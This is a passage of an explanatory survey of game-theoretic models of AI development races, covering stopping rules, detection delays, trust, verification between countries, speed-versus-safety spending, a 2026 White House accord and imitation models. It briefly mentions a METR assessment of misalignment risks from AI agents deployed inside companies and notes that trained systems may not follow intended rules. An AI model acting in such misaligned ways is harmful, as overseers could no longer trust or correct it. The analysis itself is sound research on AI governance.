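In one of the examples in Fudenberg and Koh, each firm sells in a market where the better technology wins the larger share. When the firms are level, one that advances alone raises its profit at a rate of 0.8: 0.3 because the technology is worth more, and 0.5 because it takes customers from its rival. The hazard at technology level t is 0.2e^(0.4t). It reaches 0.8 at

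τᴿ = ln(0.8/0.2)/0.4 = 3.47.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the technology never advances past this level in any equilibrium. A firm left on its own at this level would stop, because further gains would no longer outweigh the risk. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and stop too. Continuing would be worse for both, because each firm's progress would reduce the other's gain.

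The firms do not stop much earlier, because nobody can punish a firm that carries on. At t = 2, for instance, the hazard is 0.45. If one firm stopped there, the other would continue because it could still raise its profit at a rate of 0.8. The firm that had stopped could not start again. The lowest level at which the race can end is about 1.9, where a firm with no serious competitor would stop.

Perfect observation therefore ends the race, but not safely. By the time the technology reaches 3.47, there is a 78 per cent chance that a catastrophe has already happened, and even at the lower limit of 1.9 the chance is 44 per cent. Two firms that could commit to stopping together would count only the 0.3, since neither gains customers when both advance. They would stop at about 1.0, where the chance of catastrophe is 22 per cent.

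### Waiting for the other to stop first

Suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. In a second example, each firm already wants to stop if the other does. The discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is 1, which means a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe per year if time is measured in years. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25. Per unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 and racing forever is worth 1.18.

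A firm that stops alone remains exposed and loses ground until its rival notices. If the average delay before the rival notices is longer than 15 years, neither firm gains by stopping while the other races on, so endless racing, which makes catastrophe certain, is an equilibrium. At a delay of 15 years, the chance that the rival notices before a catastrophe is only 6 per cent, but safety is worth so much more than racing that even this chance is enough to justify stopping. If the average delay is shorter than 15 years, every equilibrium in this example ends the race.

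The race may still not end promptly, because each firm would like to stop second. Economists call this a war of attrition, in which both sides lose by holding out and each hopes the other will give in. With an average detection delay of one year, stopping first is worth 4.7 to a firm. If its rival has already stopped, continuing until it learns of this is worth 6.9. With an average delay of one month, the two values are 9.1 and 9.6, so holding out gains little. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast enough, the firms' expected overshoot of the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

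### A rival that may never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that if it visibly stopped, its rival would stop too. A firm might instead think that its rival dismisses the danger or wants to win regardless of the consequences. Fudenberg and Koh represent such a rival as a "crazy type" that never stops. Trust is the probability that the rival is not this type.

Two firms that are willing to stop can both do so at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. If they agree on a moment, each is tempted to continue until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. With an average delay of two years, there are three zones.

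Below about 9 per cent trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in catastrophe. Between 9 and 17 per cent, two willing firms may stop at once or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 17 per cent, a firm would rather stop first than join an endless race. The probability that two willing firms never stop then has an upper limit, which falls quickly as trust grows and is about 4 per cent at 50 per cent trust.

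Faster detection has opposite effects on the two ways of stopping. The table shows how much trust each requires.

| Average delay | To stop together | To stop first | Result at 8.3 per cent trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 7.3% | 26% | The firms may stop together or race forever |
| 12 months | 12% | 11% | They race forever |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% | One may stop first and the other follow |

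When news takes 40 months to arrive, waiting for confirmation that the other firm has stopped is so dangerous that a firm prefers to stop at the agreed moment. When news takes only a year, waiting is safe enough to be tempting. Each firm expects the other to wait, so the agreement to stop together collapses, and news is still too slow to make stopping first worthwhile. A firm is willing to stop first only when the delay falls below about seven months, because it then expects the other to respond quickly enough.

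What was lost returns only in a weaker form at that point. With 8.3 per cent trust and a six-month detection delay, the upper limit on the probability that two willing firms race forever is still 90 per cent. Even instant detection lowers that limit only to 30 per cent. Monitoring cannot fully replace trust, because a firm that stops can never be sure that its rival is the kind that responds.

The percentages are low because racing is almost suicidal in this example. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the trust needed to stop first at a delay of one year rises from 11 to 25 per cent, and the trust needed to stop together from 12 to 58 per cent. To stop racing, developers who think the danger is moderate therefore need to trust each other much more than those who think it is extreme.

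### Whether stopping ends the danger

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping ends the risk, which suits dangers that arise when developers train a stronger system whose properties nobody knows. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a pause above the safety threshold begins with a period of risk, so that model is better suited to dangers from systems already in use.

Fudenberg and Koh also work out what happens if the danger never goes away. A firm then bears the existing hazard whether or not it stops, so it cares only about how much further work adds. It stops when the growth rate of its profit is no more than

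λ′/(r + λ),

where λ is the hazard and λ′ is how fast further development raises it. Suppose that r = 0.1, a year of work adds 0.1 to the hazard, and profit would grow at a rate of 0.3. At a hazard of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.5 and the firm stops. At a hazard of 0.4, it is 0.2 and the firm continues. If stopping ended the risk, the firm would do the opposite, going on at 0.1 and stopping at 0.4.

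Firms can therefore be more willing to race in a dangerous world, because they have little left to protect if they expect a catastrophe anyway. In the example with the ceiling of 3.47, the right-hand side never reaches 0.4, and two firms that are level with each other, whose profits grow at a rate of 0.8, have no ceiling.

Gan's study of agreements between two countries includes both kinds of danger. In the calibration, full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, with half of the accumulated hazard coming from training stronger models and half from having powerful models in use. A pause immediately ends the hazard from training. The hazard from use remains but shrinks as safety research continues, and each year of research at the usual rate cuts it to 36 per cent of its previous level. Under these assumptions, a pause is worthwhile but not safe from the first day.

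Irreversible stopping is another strong assumption, since a paused laboratory can resume. If stopping is reversible, the argument for the ceiling fails. The threat to resume could then prolong a race beyond 3.47, or it could support an earlier stop by punishing a firm that continued. Fudenberg and Koh leave this case to later work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer can shorten the lag by letting outsiders watch its internal work. Fudenberg and Koh argue that firms may gain by committing to this, and cite METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, as an example of an "embedded evaluator" that could follow internal research. If everyone can see capabilities before deployment, a firm that speeds up loses its head start.

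This works only if the information reaches the rival in time. The delay that matters is the time between the change in behaviour and the response, including the time an evaluator takes to notice the change, publish the finding and be believed. In the trigger example with an even chance of AGI each year, the limit was ten months. Suppose an evaluator reports every three months, publishes three months later, and the rival needs another three months to react. The response to a defection just after one report would take nine months, and the agreement would hold. If the company could delay publication by a further three months, the total would be a year and the agreement would fail. A company's right to delay or remove findings therefore matters more here than the number of evaluators or how much they see.

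To shorten the lag in these models, an evaluator would also have to track the scale of training runs and the capabilities of unreleased systems at both companies. In May 2026, METR published a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents deployed inside companies. Such an assessment may be valuable, but a rival cannot learn from it whether a company has increased its speed. Evaluating only one company would protect its rival but leave the evaluated company exposed.

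Publishing too much can be harmful. A report on the capabilities of each company's unreleased systems might reveal that two rivals are almost level, which is when Emery-Xu and colleagues expect openness to be most harmful. A finding that a company has or has not kept to an agreed limit would support a trigger strategy and reveal less. The limit itself would still reveal something, so reporting on compliance could never be fully separated from reporting on capabilities.

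Evaluators can do little about doubts over a rival's intentions. They can confirm that a company has stopped, but not what it would do if its competitor stopped first. *Racing to Ruin* even suggests that when trust is low, partial improvements in monitoring could backfire by encouraging each company to wait for the evaluator's report on the other. That result depends on quite specific numbers. The clearer lesson is that companies may need an agreed stopping date as well as better monitoring.

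### Verification between countries

Governments face the same problem but have no shared legal system. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China start by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and how their internal capabilities are developing. Knowing the locations would help inspectors later. The capability updates carry the risk just described, although they could also reassure a country that overestimates its rival.

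Scher describes inspections by a technical body with staff from some of the participating countries, and notes that the choice of inspector affects both how acceptable an agreement is and how much it endangers each country's secrets. Governments have fewer tools for verifying intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that developers set for their AI systems. But current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour, and proving to another country that a system follows such rules is an unsolved technical problem.

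In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a paused leader, so the leader would have to verify the follower's progress quickly enough to discover a secret advance and respond within that time. Catching up takes longer than six months because 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source dwindles as the gap closes.

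Computing power doubles every six months during the pause. By month 18.9, when monitoring becomes too expensive for the agreement to last, the window has shrunk to 6.9 months.

The monitoring needed is inversely proportional to the time available to detect a violation. If inspectors find violations at random times, they need a detection rate of 0.13 a month to have an 80 per cent chance of finding one within 12 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months, which raises the required rate to 0.37. Gan likewise finds that such a follower requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Countries with the most similar computing power would thus need the strictest inspections.

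Even with monitoring at half the assumed cost, Gan's agreement lasts less than three years. That is shorter than the pause in Plan A, a scenario by the research group AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. A five-year pause would need some combination of cheaper monitoring, faster responses and joint safety research, or a limit on the growth of computing power, because that growth shrinks the window.

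Gan took several inputs from a separate worked example by the same research group and presents them as illustrations, not estimates. The model also counts only the resources used for monitoring and omits the security risk. Inspectors who can see enough to catch a violation may also see where a country is vulnerable, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that this is why arms control is rare. Including this risk in the model would end the agreement sooner and might prevent it altogether.

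## How competition divides resources between speed and safety

Each developer has limited computing power, money and skilled staff, and cannot use the same resources for both speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, make how firms divide resources between the two the central choice in their model. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry devotes more of it to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

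### Why more firms spend more on speed

A small model with the same ingredients shows how this can happen. Its equations are an illustration, not the ones in the paper. Each of N firms has resources R and spends a fraction q of them on speed, so it reaches AGI at the rate x = Rq. Its AGI then causes a catastrophe with probability d = q/2, which is 50 per cent if the firm spends nothing on safety. The first firm to reach AGI gets 1 if the system is safe, and a catastrophe costs every firm 1. At a discount rate r, firm i expects

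Uᵢ = [xᵢ(1 − dᵢ) − Σ xⱼdⱼ] / (r + Σ xⱼ),

where the sums cover all firms, including i. Each firm chooses the speed that maximises this, and if all of them are alike, the equilibrium satisfies

r(1 − 4d) + x[(N − 1) − (3N − 1)d] = 0.

The table uses a discount rate of 0.1 and a total pool of 0.2, divided equally. The last column gives each firm's expected gain or loss when one of them reaches AGI, which is (1 − d)/N − d.

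| Number of firms | Share spent on speed | Chance that AGI causes a catastrophe | Expected gain per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 18% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 46% | 23% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 52% | 26% | −0.07 |
| 6 | 54% | 27% | −0.15 |

With more rivals, a firm has less reason to be careful, because its own system is less likely to arrive first and determine the outcome for everyone.

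Three is the critical number of firms in this example. With four, each firm expects to lose 0.07 when AGI arrives and would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that dropped out would expect to lose 0.26, because it would still face the 26 per cent risk from the others without any chance of the prize. Dziuda likewise explains in an article by her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would harm a firm even if it stayed out of the race, so it might as well compete and hope to win. The same kind of race occurs in Tan's suicide region, which firms enter when AGI is worth too little to justify the risk. In this example, the entry of one more competitor can be enough to cause such a race.

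A firm beyond the critical number loses by quitting alone but gains from a rule that slows every firm. Bueno de Mesquita thinks this could explain why the heads of AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions in development.

### When extra resources make firms safer

In the paper, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. In the small model, likewise, when R rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the risk falls from 23.9 to 21.4 per cent with two firms, stays at 25 per cent with three, and rises from 25.9 to 27.0 per cent with four.

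Impatience explains why ample resources lead two firms to spend a larger share on safety but four firms to spend a larger share on speed. Two firms expect to gain from AGI, so they cut some safety work to have it sooner. With ample resources it will arrive soon anyway, so they can be more cautious. Four firms expect to lose from AGI, so they have a reason to go slowly and delay it. That reason weakens when ample resources make a long delay impossible.

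A limit on computing power may therefore help in a crowded race but do harm in a race between two firms. Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain. In the small model, reducing four firms to two with the same total resources lowers the risk from 26 to 23 per cent, and generous support lowers it by up to three more percentage points. These effects are modest, partly because the risk in this example depends on the share of resources that goes to safety. If it depended on the amount, extra resources would be more likely to reduce it.

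Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing itself to caution, because its competitors respond by slowing down. For the two firms in the table, self-interest supports only a small commitment. If one firm commits to spending 40 per cent on speed instead of 46, the other cuts its own share for speed by less than one percentage point, and the first ends up 0.4 per cent better off. If the first firm commits to 20 per cent instead, the risk of catastrophe falls to 18 per cent, but that firm loses 44 per cent of its expected payoff.

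Another policy the paper considers is a public AGI project that puts safety first. It offers a safer route to AGI and may also make private competitors more careful, though the paper finds that it helps only in some environments.

### A model in which two rivals are the worst number

A year earlier, one of the three co-authors had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025). In that model, each player chooses how much to restrict its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology stronger, but a technology stronger than some unknown level causes a catastrophe, so the player with the fewest restrictions determines whether one happens. If there is no catastrophe, player i wins with probability xᵢ^α / Σ xⱼ^α, where xᵢ is the strength of its technology and α measures how much strength matters. The winner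 gets π, and everyone loses 1 in a catastrophe.

In Polborn's numerical example, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium short of complete recklessness is

1 / [1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)].

If the prize is a tenth as large as the players' loss from a catastrophe (π = 0.1) and α = 30, two players accept a 42 per cent risk of catastrophe, three accept 39 per cent, five accept 32 per cent and ten accept 21 per cent. If α is only 3, the risk is below 7 per cent.

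The two models differ in how much danger a player adds by speeding up. In both, speeding up from a tie raises a player's chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N², which falls as the number of players, N, grows. In the small model above, the added danger matters only if that player wins, which has probability 1/N, so the gain relative to the danger is proportional to (N − 1)/N and rises with N. In Polborn's model, a player that moves ahead of the rest increases the danger for everyone whether or not it wins, so the relative gain is proportional to (N − 1)/N² and falls with N.

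Whether fewer developers would make AGI safer depends on where the danger comes from. If only the first system can cause a catastrophe, merging competitors reduces the risk. If the least restricted system can cause one even when its developer loses, a race between two developers is the worst case, at least when the value of the prize doesn't exceed the harm from the catastrophe. In that case, adding developers improves only the safest equilibrium. Everyone being completely reckless is always an equilibrium as well, because a single developer cannot reduce the danger while the others stay reckless.

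### Research shares in a calibrated race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race among three laboratories, using the same account of AI progress as Gan's work on agreements between countries. The race covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each laboratory chooses one constant share x of its computing power for capability research. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and customers get the rest. Computing power again doubles every six months, but quadrupling the amount used for research only doubles the speed of progress. A laboratory with a research share of 50 per cent finishes in 18 months. With any other share it takes T months, where

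2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x).

Halving the share to 25 per cent raises T only to 22.1 months, because a slower laboratory has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages.

The hazard rate at capability F is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S).

The first term covers systems in use, and the second covers the training of stronger ones. S is safety knowledge, which grows by 0.086 a month. If all laboratories use the 50 per cent share, the total hazard over the whole period is 1.39, which gives a 75 per cent chance of a catastrophe.

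A month of delay subtracts about 0.108 from this total, because safety researchers get another month to reduce the later danger, but adds about 0.026, because everyone lives with the existing systems for another month. Gan calls the net reduction the value of a month, V. At a 50 per cent research share it is about 0.083, or 8.3 per cent a month. V is usually higher when laboratories race harder, because more danger is left for safety research to remove.

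Finally, the laboratories compete for a commercial prize. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize Π, set at three times B. A month's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan uses κ = 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5, and a laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time. Laboratory n therefore expects

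exp(−(H₁ + … + H_N)/N) × e^(−rTₙ) × (Πpₙ + B),

where pₙ is its chance of winning and Hₘ is the total hazard if every laboratory chose the same share as laboratory m.

### The hurdle for one more month of delay

Suppose N laboratories are level in the race and one considers arriving a month sooner. This would raise the total hazard by only V/N, because that laboratory's system accounts for 1/N of the danger. The laboratory would gain r by getting its payoff sooner, and it would also improve its odds of winning.

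The month raises its chance of winning by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying that by the prize Π and dividing by the Π/N + B that it already expects gives a proportional gain of κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the laboratories could win. The laboratory stops speeding up when cost and gain are equal:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying by N gives the racing hurdle, the value a month must have before a laboratory will accept the delay:

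V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three laboratories, r = 0.25 per cent a month and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25, which Gan rounds to 8.3 per cent a month. Of this, 0.25 comes from ordinary discounting, 0.5 from each laboratory ignoring two thirds of the hazard it creates, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

A common rule would set the same research share for every developer. No developer would gain an advantage from a higher share, and together they would bear the whole hazard, so they would accept a month's delay whenever V was at least r, or 0.25 per cent. The table gives the results.

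| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four laboratories race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

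The common rule allows only a tiny share of computing power for research, but computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months. By the end, 0.06 per cent of it is more than three times what a racing laboratory used for research at the start. This share maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, which leaves out the benefits of AI to customers and the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so it is not the best share for society.

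The hurdle is 5.0 per cent with two laboratories and 10.6 per cent with four. Four laboratories never reach it, so they put everything into research except the 5 per cent for safety. In these comparisons, the total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of laboratories. Gan also tries a version where each new laboratory adds its own hazard, and there the hurdle is highest with three laboratories and falls to 8.0 per cent with four. Each of the four is slightly more cautious than before, but total risk still rises because more systems can fail.

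### How much the prize is to blame

Taking the contest away first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent. This closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, which suggests that the prize causes nearly all of the problem. But suppose that each laboratory first begins to count all of the hazard it creates while still competing for the prize. The hurdle falls to

r + κ(N − 1)π/N = 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75 per cent.

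Research drops to 3.1 per cent of computing power, and the risk drops to 33 per cent. If the contest comes second in the order, it closes only 39 per cent of the gap. Gan reports 65 per cent, the average over the two orders.

Dividing the hurdle between causes has the same weakness. The contest contributes 7.5 only because laboratories ignore two thirds of the hazard, which triples the weight of every private gain from speed. If they counted the whole hazard, the contest would add 2.5. The other 5 comes from the two causes acting together, so no calculation can assign it to either one.

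### What the calibration takes for granted

The 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the three companies are again judgments from the AI Futures Project's worked example, as is the 40 per cent risk that would remain under strict safety rules. Gan uses the 40 per cent figure to set the rate at which safety knowledge grows.

The 50 per cent research share is also an assumption. Gan chooses κ to make racing laboratories pick that share, so the model doesn't predict how fast they race. The 7.5 is what is left of the 8.3 after subtracting discounting and the ignored hazard. It may represent a commercial prize, but it would also include any other motive for speed, such as national rivalry or a belief that the danger is exaggerated.

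The results depend most on the level of risk. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent, a common rule still reduces it to about 4 per cent, but a month of delay is worth only 1.7 per cent. Removing the contest for the prize then closes 69 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule if it comes first, and 20 per cent if it comes second. On average, the ignored hazard explains more of the gap than the prize does.

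The calibration fails below a risk of about 12 per cent. At 10 per cent, a month of delay is worth 0.63 per cent, less than the 0.75 per cent that discounting and ignored hazard contribute on their own, so laboratories would put more than half their computing power into research even with no prize to win. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers find median risk estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, which are below that threshold. Those surveys cover AI in general, and a takeoff at full speed should be more dangerous than average, but a reader who accepts the researchers' numbers can't use this model to blame the prize.

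The calibration also fails if a full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months. The same danger is packed into fewer months, so the loss from each extra month of exposure is larger: 6.4 per cent with a nine-month takeoff, compared with 2.6 per cent with an 18-month one. A month of safety research saves about 11 per cent in both cases. With a nine-month takeoff, the value of a month peaks at a research share of 16 per cent and declines after that. A laboratory whose rivals chose 50 per cent would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible, so 50 per cent can't be an equilibrium. Such a short takeoff is plausible, since the median forecasts that Gan cites for this stage run from 9 to 18 months. If κ stays at 0.075, the race gets faster, and laboratories with a takeoff of 9 or 12 months spend 95 per cent of their computing power on research.

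Delay also improves safety too little for any value of κ to work if strict safety rules would leave a risk above about 49 per cent, or if more than about 79 per cent of the hazard comes from systems already in use.

### Fewer laboratories and one that holds back

In Gan's model, the risk falls from 75 to 53 per cent if one of three laboratories closes. In a merger, however, the two remaining laboratories would also take over the third's computing power. With the same 50 per cent research share, the takeoff would then take about 16 months instead of 18.

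One laboratory restraining itself reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all three. If one adopts the 0.06 per cent share, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This is 27 per cent of the reduction that would occur if all three were bound to that share. If the one laboratory restrains itself only to 10 per cent, the other two reduce their shares only to 46 per cent.

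Gan disagrees here with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who expect competitors to respond to a credible commitment by slowing down. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint improves its rivals' odds, with two opposing effects. A laboratory with better odds gains more of the prize from each extra month of speed, but it also has more to lose in proportion to that gain. Rivals respond to a small restraint by slowing down only if the prize is large enough:

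Π/B > N(N − 2).

With three laboratories, slight restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize, Π, is more than three times B. In Gan's example, Π is exactly three times B, so slight restraint has no effect on the others. With four laboratories, Π must be more than eight times B. If it is smaller, slight restraint by one laboratory makes the others go faster.

### Publishing every finding at once

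Apart from a common rule, complete openness is the best policy in Gan's model. If every laboratory immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities, they all work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and speed no longer affects who wins the prize.

Openness also makes each laboratory take all the danger into account. If one of three laboratories does more research, the shared frontier advances a third as much as if all three did. The laboratory therefore gets a third of the benefit of earlier arrival and causes a third of the hazard. Because both are reduced by the same proportion, it weighs the benefit against the danger exactly as the common rule does. The average research share falls to 0.06 per cent, compared with 0.33 per cent if the contest disappears but the frontiers stay separate.

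This result holds only if laboratories publish all their findings immediately. A laboratory that kept its findings private and got six months ahead of two open rivals would raise its chance of winning from 33 to 44 per cent, so each has a reason to withhold its findings. Publication would need enforcement, as a speed limit would, and hidden findings may be harder to detect than large training runs. Gan also points out that published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. If those rivals kept their own work private, they would learn from an open American industry while still competing.

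### Compulsory safety work and cheaper computing power

A government might instead require each laboratory to spend more on safety. Gan finds that laboratories would respond by racing harder, because safety work makes speed less dangerous.

| Compulsory safety share | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5.0% |
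| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4.1% |

More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it yielded 25 per cent more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if nobody changed speed. But the laboratories raise their research share to 61 per cent, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Across Gan's cases with better safety research, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. Better safety research always reduces the risk here, unlike in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where it could raise the overall risk.

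When safety takes 25 per cent of computing power, the laboratories already put all the rest into research and have none left to divert from customers. A higher safety requirement would therefore start to slow them, but only slightly. If safety took 60 per cent, research could take at most 40 per cent, and the takeoff period would last about 19 months, compared with 18 at the original 50 per cent.

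*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a 2023 working paper by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, examines compute prices and safety subsidies. Cheaper computing power lets every developer buy more for the same money, but the models in this section give different results for what happens next. In the small model, cheaper computing power lowers the risk when there are two firms and raises it when there are four.

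In Gan's model, doubling each laboratory's computing power does not speed up a race among three laboratories. Each would cut the share it spends on research from 50 to 25 per cent, give the rest to customers and still finish in 18 months. Computing power given to customers has no value in the laboratories' payoffs, so they must already have as much as they want for research. In a race among four, the laboratories already devote the maximum 95 per cent to research and would use the extra power to go faster. A tax or limit on computing power therefore slows a race only if a shortage of it is holding the developers back.

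The effect of cheaper computing power also depends on how much it increases performance and safety work. Suppose the danger depends on the ratio of a system's performance to the safety work behind it. If doubling the computing power doubles performance but increases safety work by only 50%, the ratio rises by a third when developers divide their computing power between the two in the same shares as before. Cheaper computing power would then make the race more dangerous, but it would make it safer if safety work scaled better than performance.

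### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", dates from 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the heads of the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. According to Gan, who quotes from the text, each company is to set up four layers of oversight:

1. internal controls to track what its models can do and how well aligned they are, for instance where cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons are a concern;
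2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a step towards a standard for self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

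Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race. The accord sets no terms for how fast the companies develop AI, so each of them still faces the 8.3 per cent hurdle. Audits might lead to more safety work, but even a safety share of 25 per cent would leave the risk at 54 per cent, and making the four layers compulsory would not change this. The political message at the signing fits this reading. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

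But the conclusion depends partly on how Gan models an audit, which can only raise the amount or quality of safety work. A real auditor might also find a fault that delays a training run or a release. If such reviews slowed all the companies equally, they would work like a common rule, and a shared slowdown of up to 12 months could reduce the risk from 75 to 47 per cent. Gan's four layers include no explicit power to delay an AI model, though a board committee could press for a delay. If only the most careful companies delayed, the effect would be closer to that of one laboratory's restraint.

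Gan adds that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold either, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. This follows from the assumption that the laboratories choose their research shares only once. With Gan's numbers, a laboratory expects 1.59B if all three keep to the common share, 2.24B if it races at 50 per cent and the others never respond, and 0.48B if all three race. It would therefore break a pledge that nobody monitored. But if rivals either respond at once or never, a laboratory would keep the pledge when the chance of a response is above about 37 per cent.

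The accord does little to raise that chance, because it doesn't require the companies to publish their audit results. The regular meetings could help, since companies that already set safety standards together could also discuss speed there. But Gan cites a law firm's warning that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products would be harder to defend than one about safety controls. Gan distinguishes limits on research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless.

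## What simulations and experiments with people and language models show

In the models described so far, players calculate their best strategy. Real developers may instead copy whatever seems to succeed for others, or react to a rival without much calculation. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built a race model based on imitation in *To regulate or not*, and researchers have since run versions of it with people and with language models.

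### A race in which strategies spread by imitation

Two developers compete to finish W steps of development, and the first to finish wins a prize B. In each round, a developer plays Safe or Unsafe. Safe play costs 1 and moves it forward one step. Unsafe play costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. The developers also share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speeds. A developer that always plays Unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned but doesn't affect its rival's earnings. Playing Unsafe half the time halves that probability.

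A developer can always play Safe, always play Unsafe, or play conditionally, which means starting with Safe and then copying its rival's last move. In a simulated population of 100, each player sometimes compares its payoff with another's and copies that player's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference)).

The difference is how much more the other player earns, and β measures how strongly it affects whether a player copies the other's strategy. Strategies that earn more tend to spread, though players sometimes copy one that earns less.

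In short races, the prize matters far more than the market. The table gives a developer's average payoff per round as a multiple of B/W.

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Developer plays Unsafe | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Developers do better if all play Safe than if all play Unsafe when 1/2 exceeds (1 − p)s/2, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe play tends to spread when it earns more than Unsafe play in an evenly split population. This requires 1/2 to exceed (1 − p)(s + s/2), or

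p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If s = 1.5, the cutoffs are 33 and 78 per cent. Safe play spreads above 78 per cent, and Unsafe play spreads below it. Unsafe play leaves everyone worse off between the two cutoffs, but makes the developers better off below 33 per cent. Conditional play has the same cutoff as constant Safe play, because a developer that falls behind in the first round never catches up.

The claim that Unsafe play can be better for everyone depends on averaging payoffs over rounds, so that winning the same prize in two thirds of the time counts as winning 1.5 times as much. Averaging makes sense if the players can immediately start another equally valuable race. AGI arrives only once, so total winnings are a better measure, apart from ordinary discounting. With total winnings, s drops out of the table. Developers then do better if all play Safe at any positive risk, and Safe play spreads when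 the risk is above 67 per cent. Both measures count only the developers' own payoffs.

Safe play spreads less easily when there are more developers, because a single Unsafe developer can beat all the Safe ones. With five developers, the upper cutoff rises from 78 to 94 per cent, while the lower one stays at 33 per cent.

In very long races, the prize hardly matters and market income decides the outcome. Two Safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two Unsafe developers earn 2 each before any setback, so Unsafe play is better for both if p is below 50 per cent. But conditional play tends to displace constant Unsafe play once p exceeds 25 per cent. When p is between 25 and 50 per cent, the developers therefore end up more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in that range.

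This conclusion depends on the odd assumption that a conditional developer facing an Unsafe rival is exempt from setbacks because it finishes behind, even though it plays Unsafe itself in every round but the first. In a variant where a setback also wipes out the rival's payoff, conditional play spreads only above 50 per cent, and the excess caution disappears.

The same variant leaves the cutoffs for short races unchanged, because a Safe developer has already lost the prize to its Unsafe rival and loses almost nothing more from the setback. The variant therefore still differs from a catastrophe that destroys what developers had outside the race.

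### Players with unequal numbers of rivals

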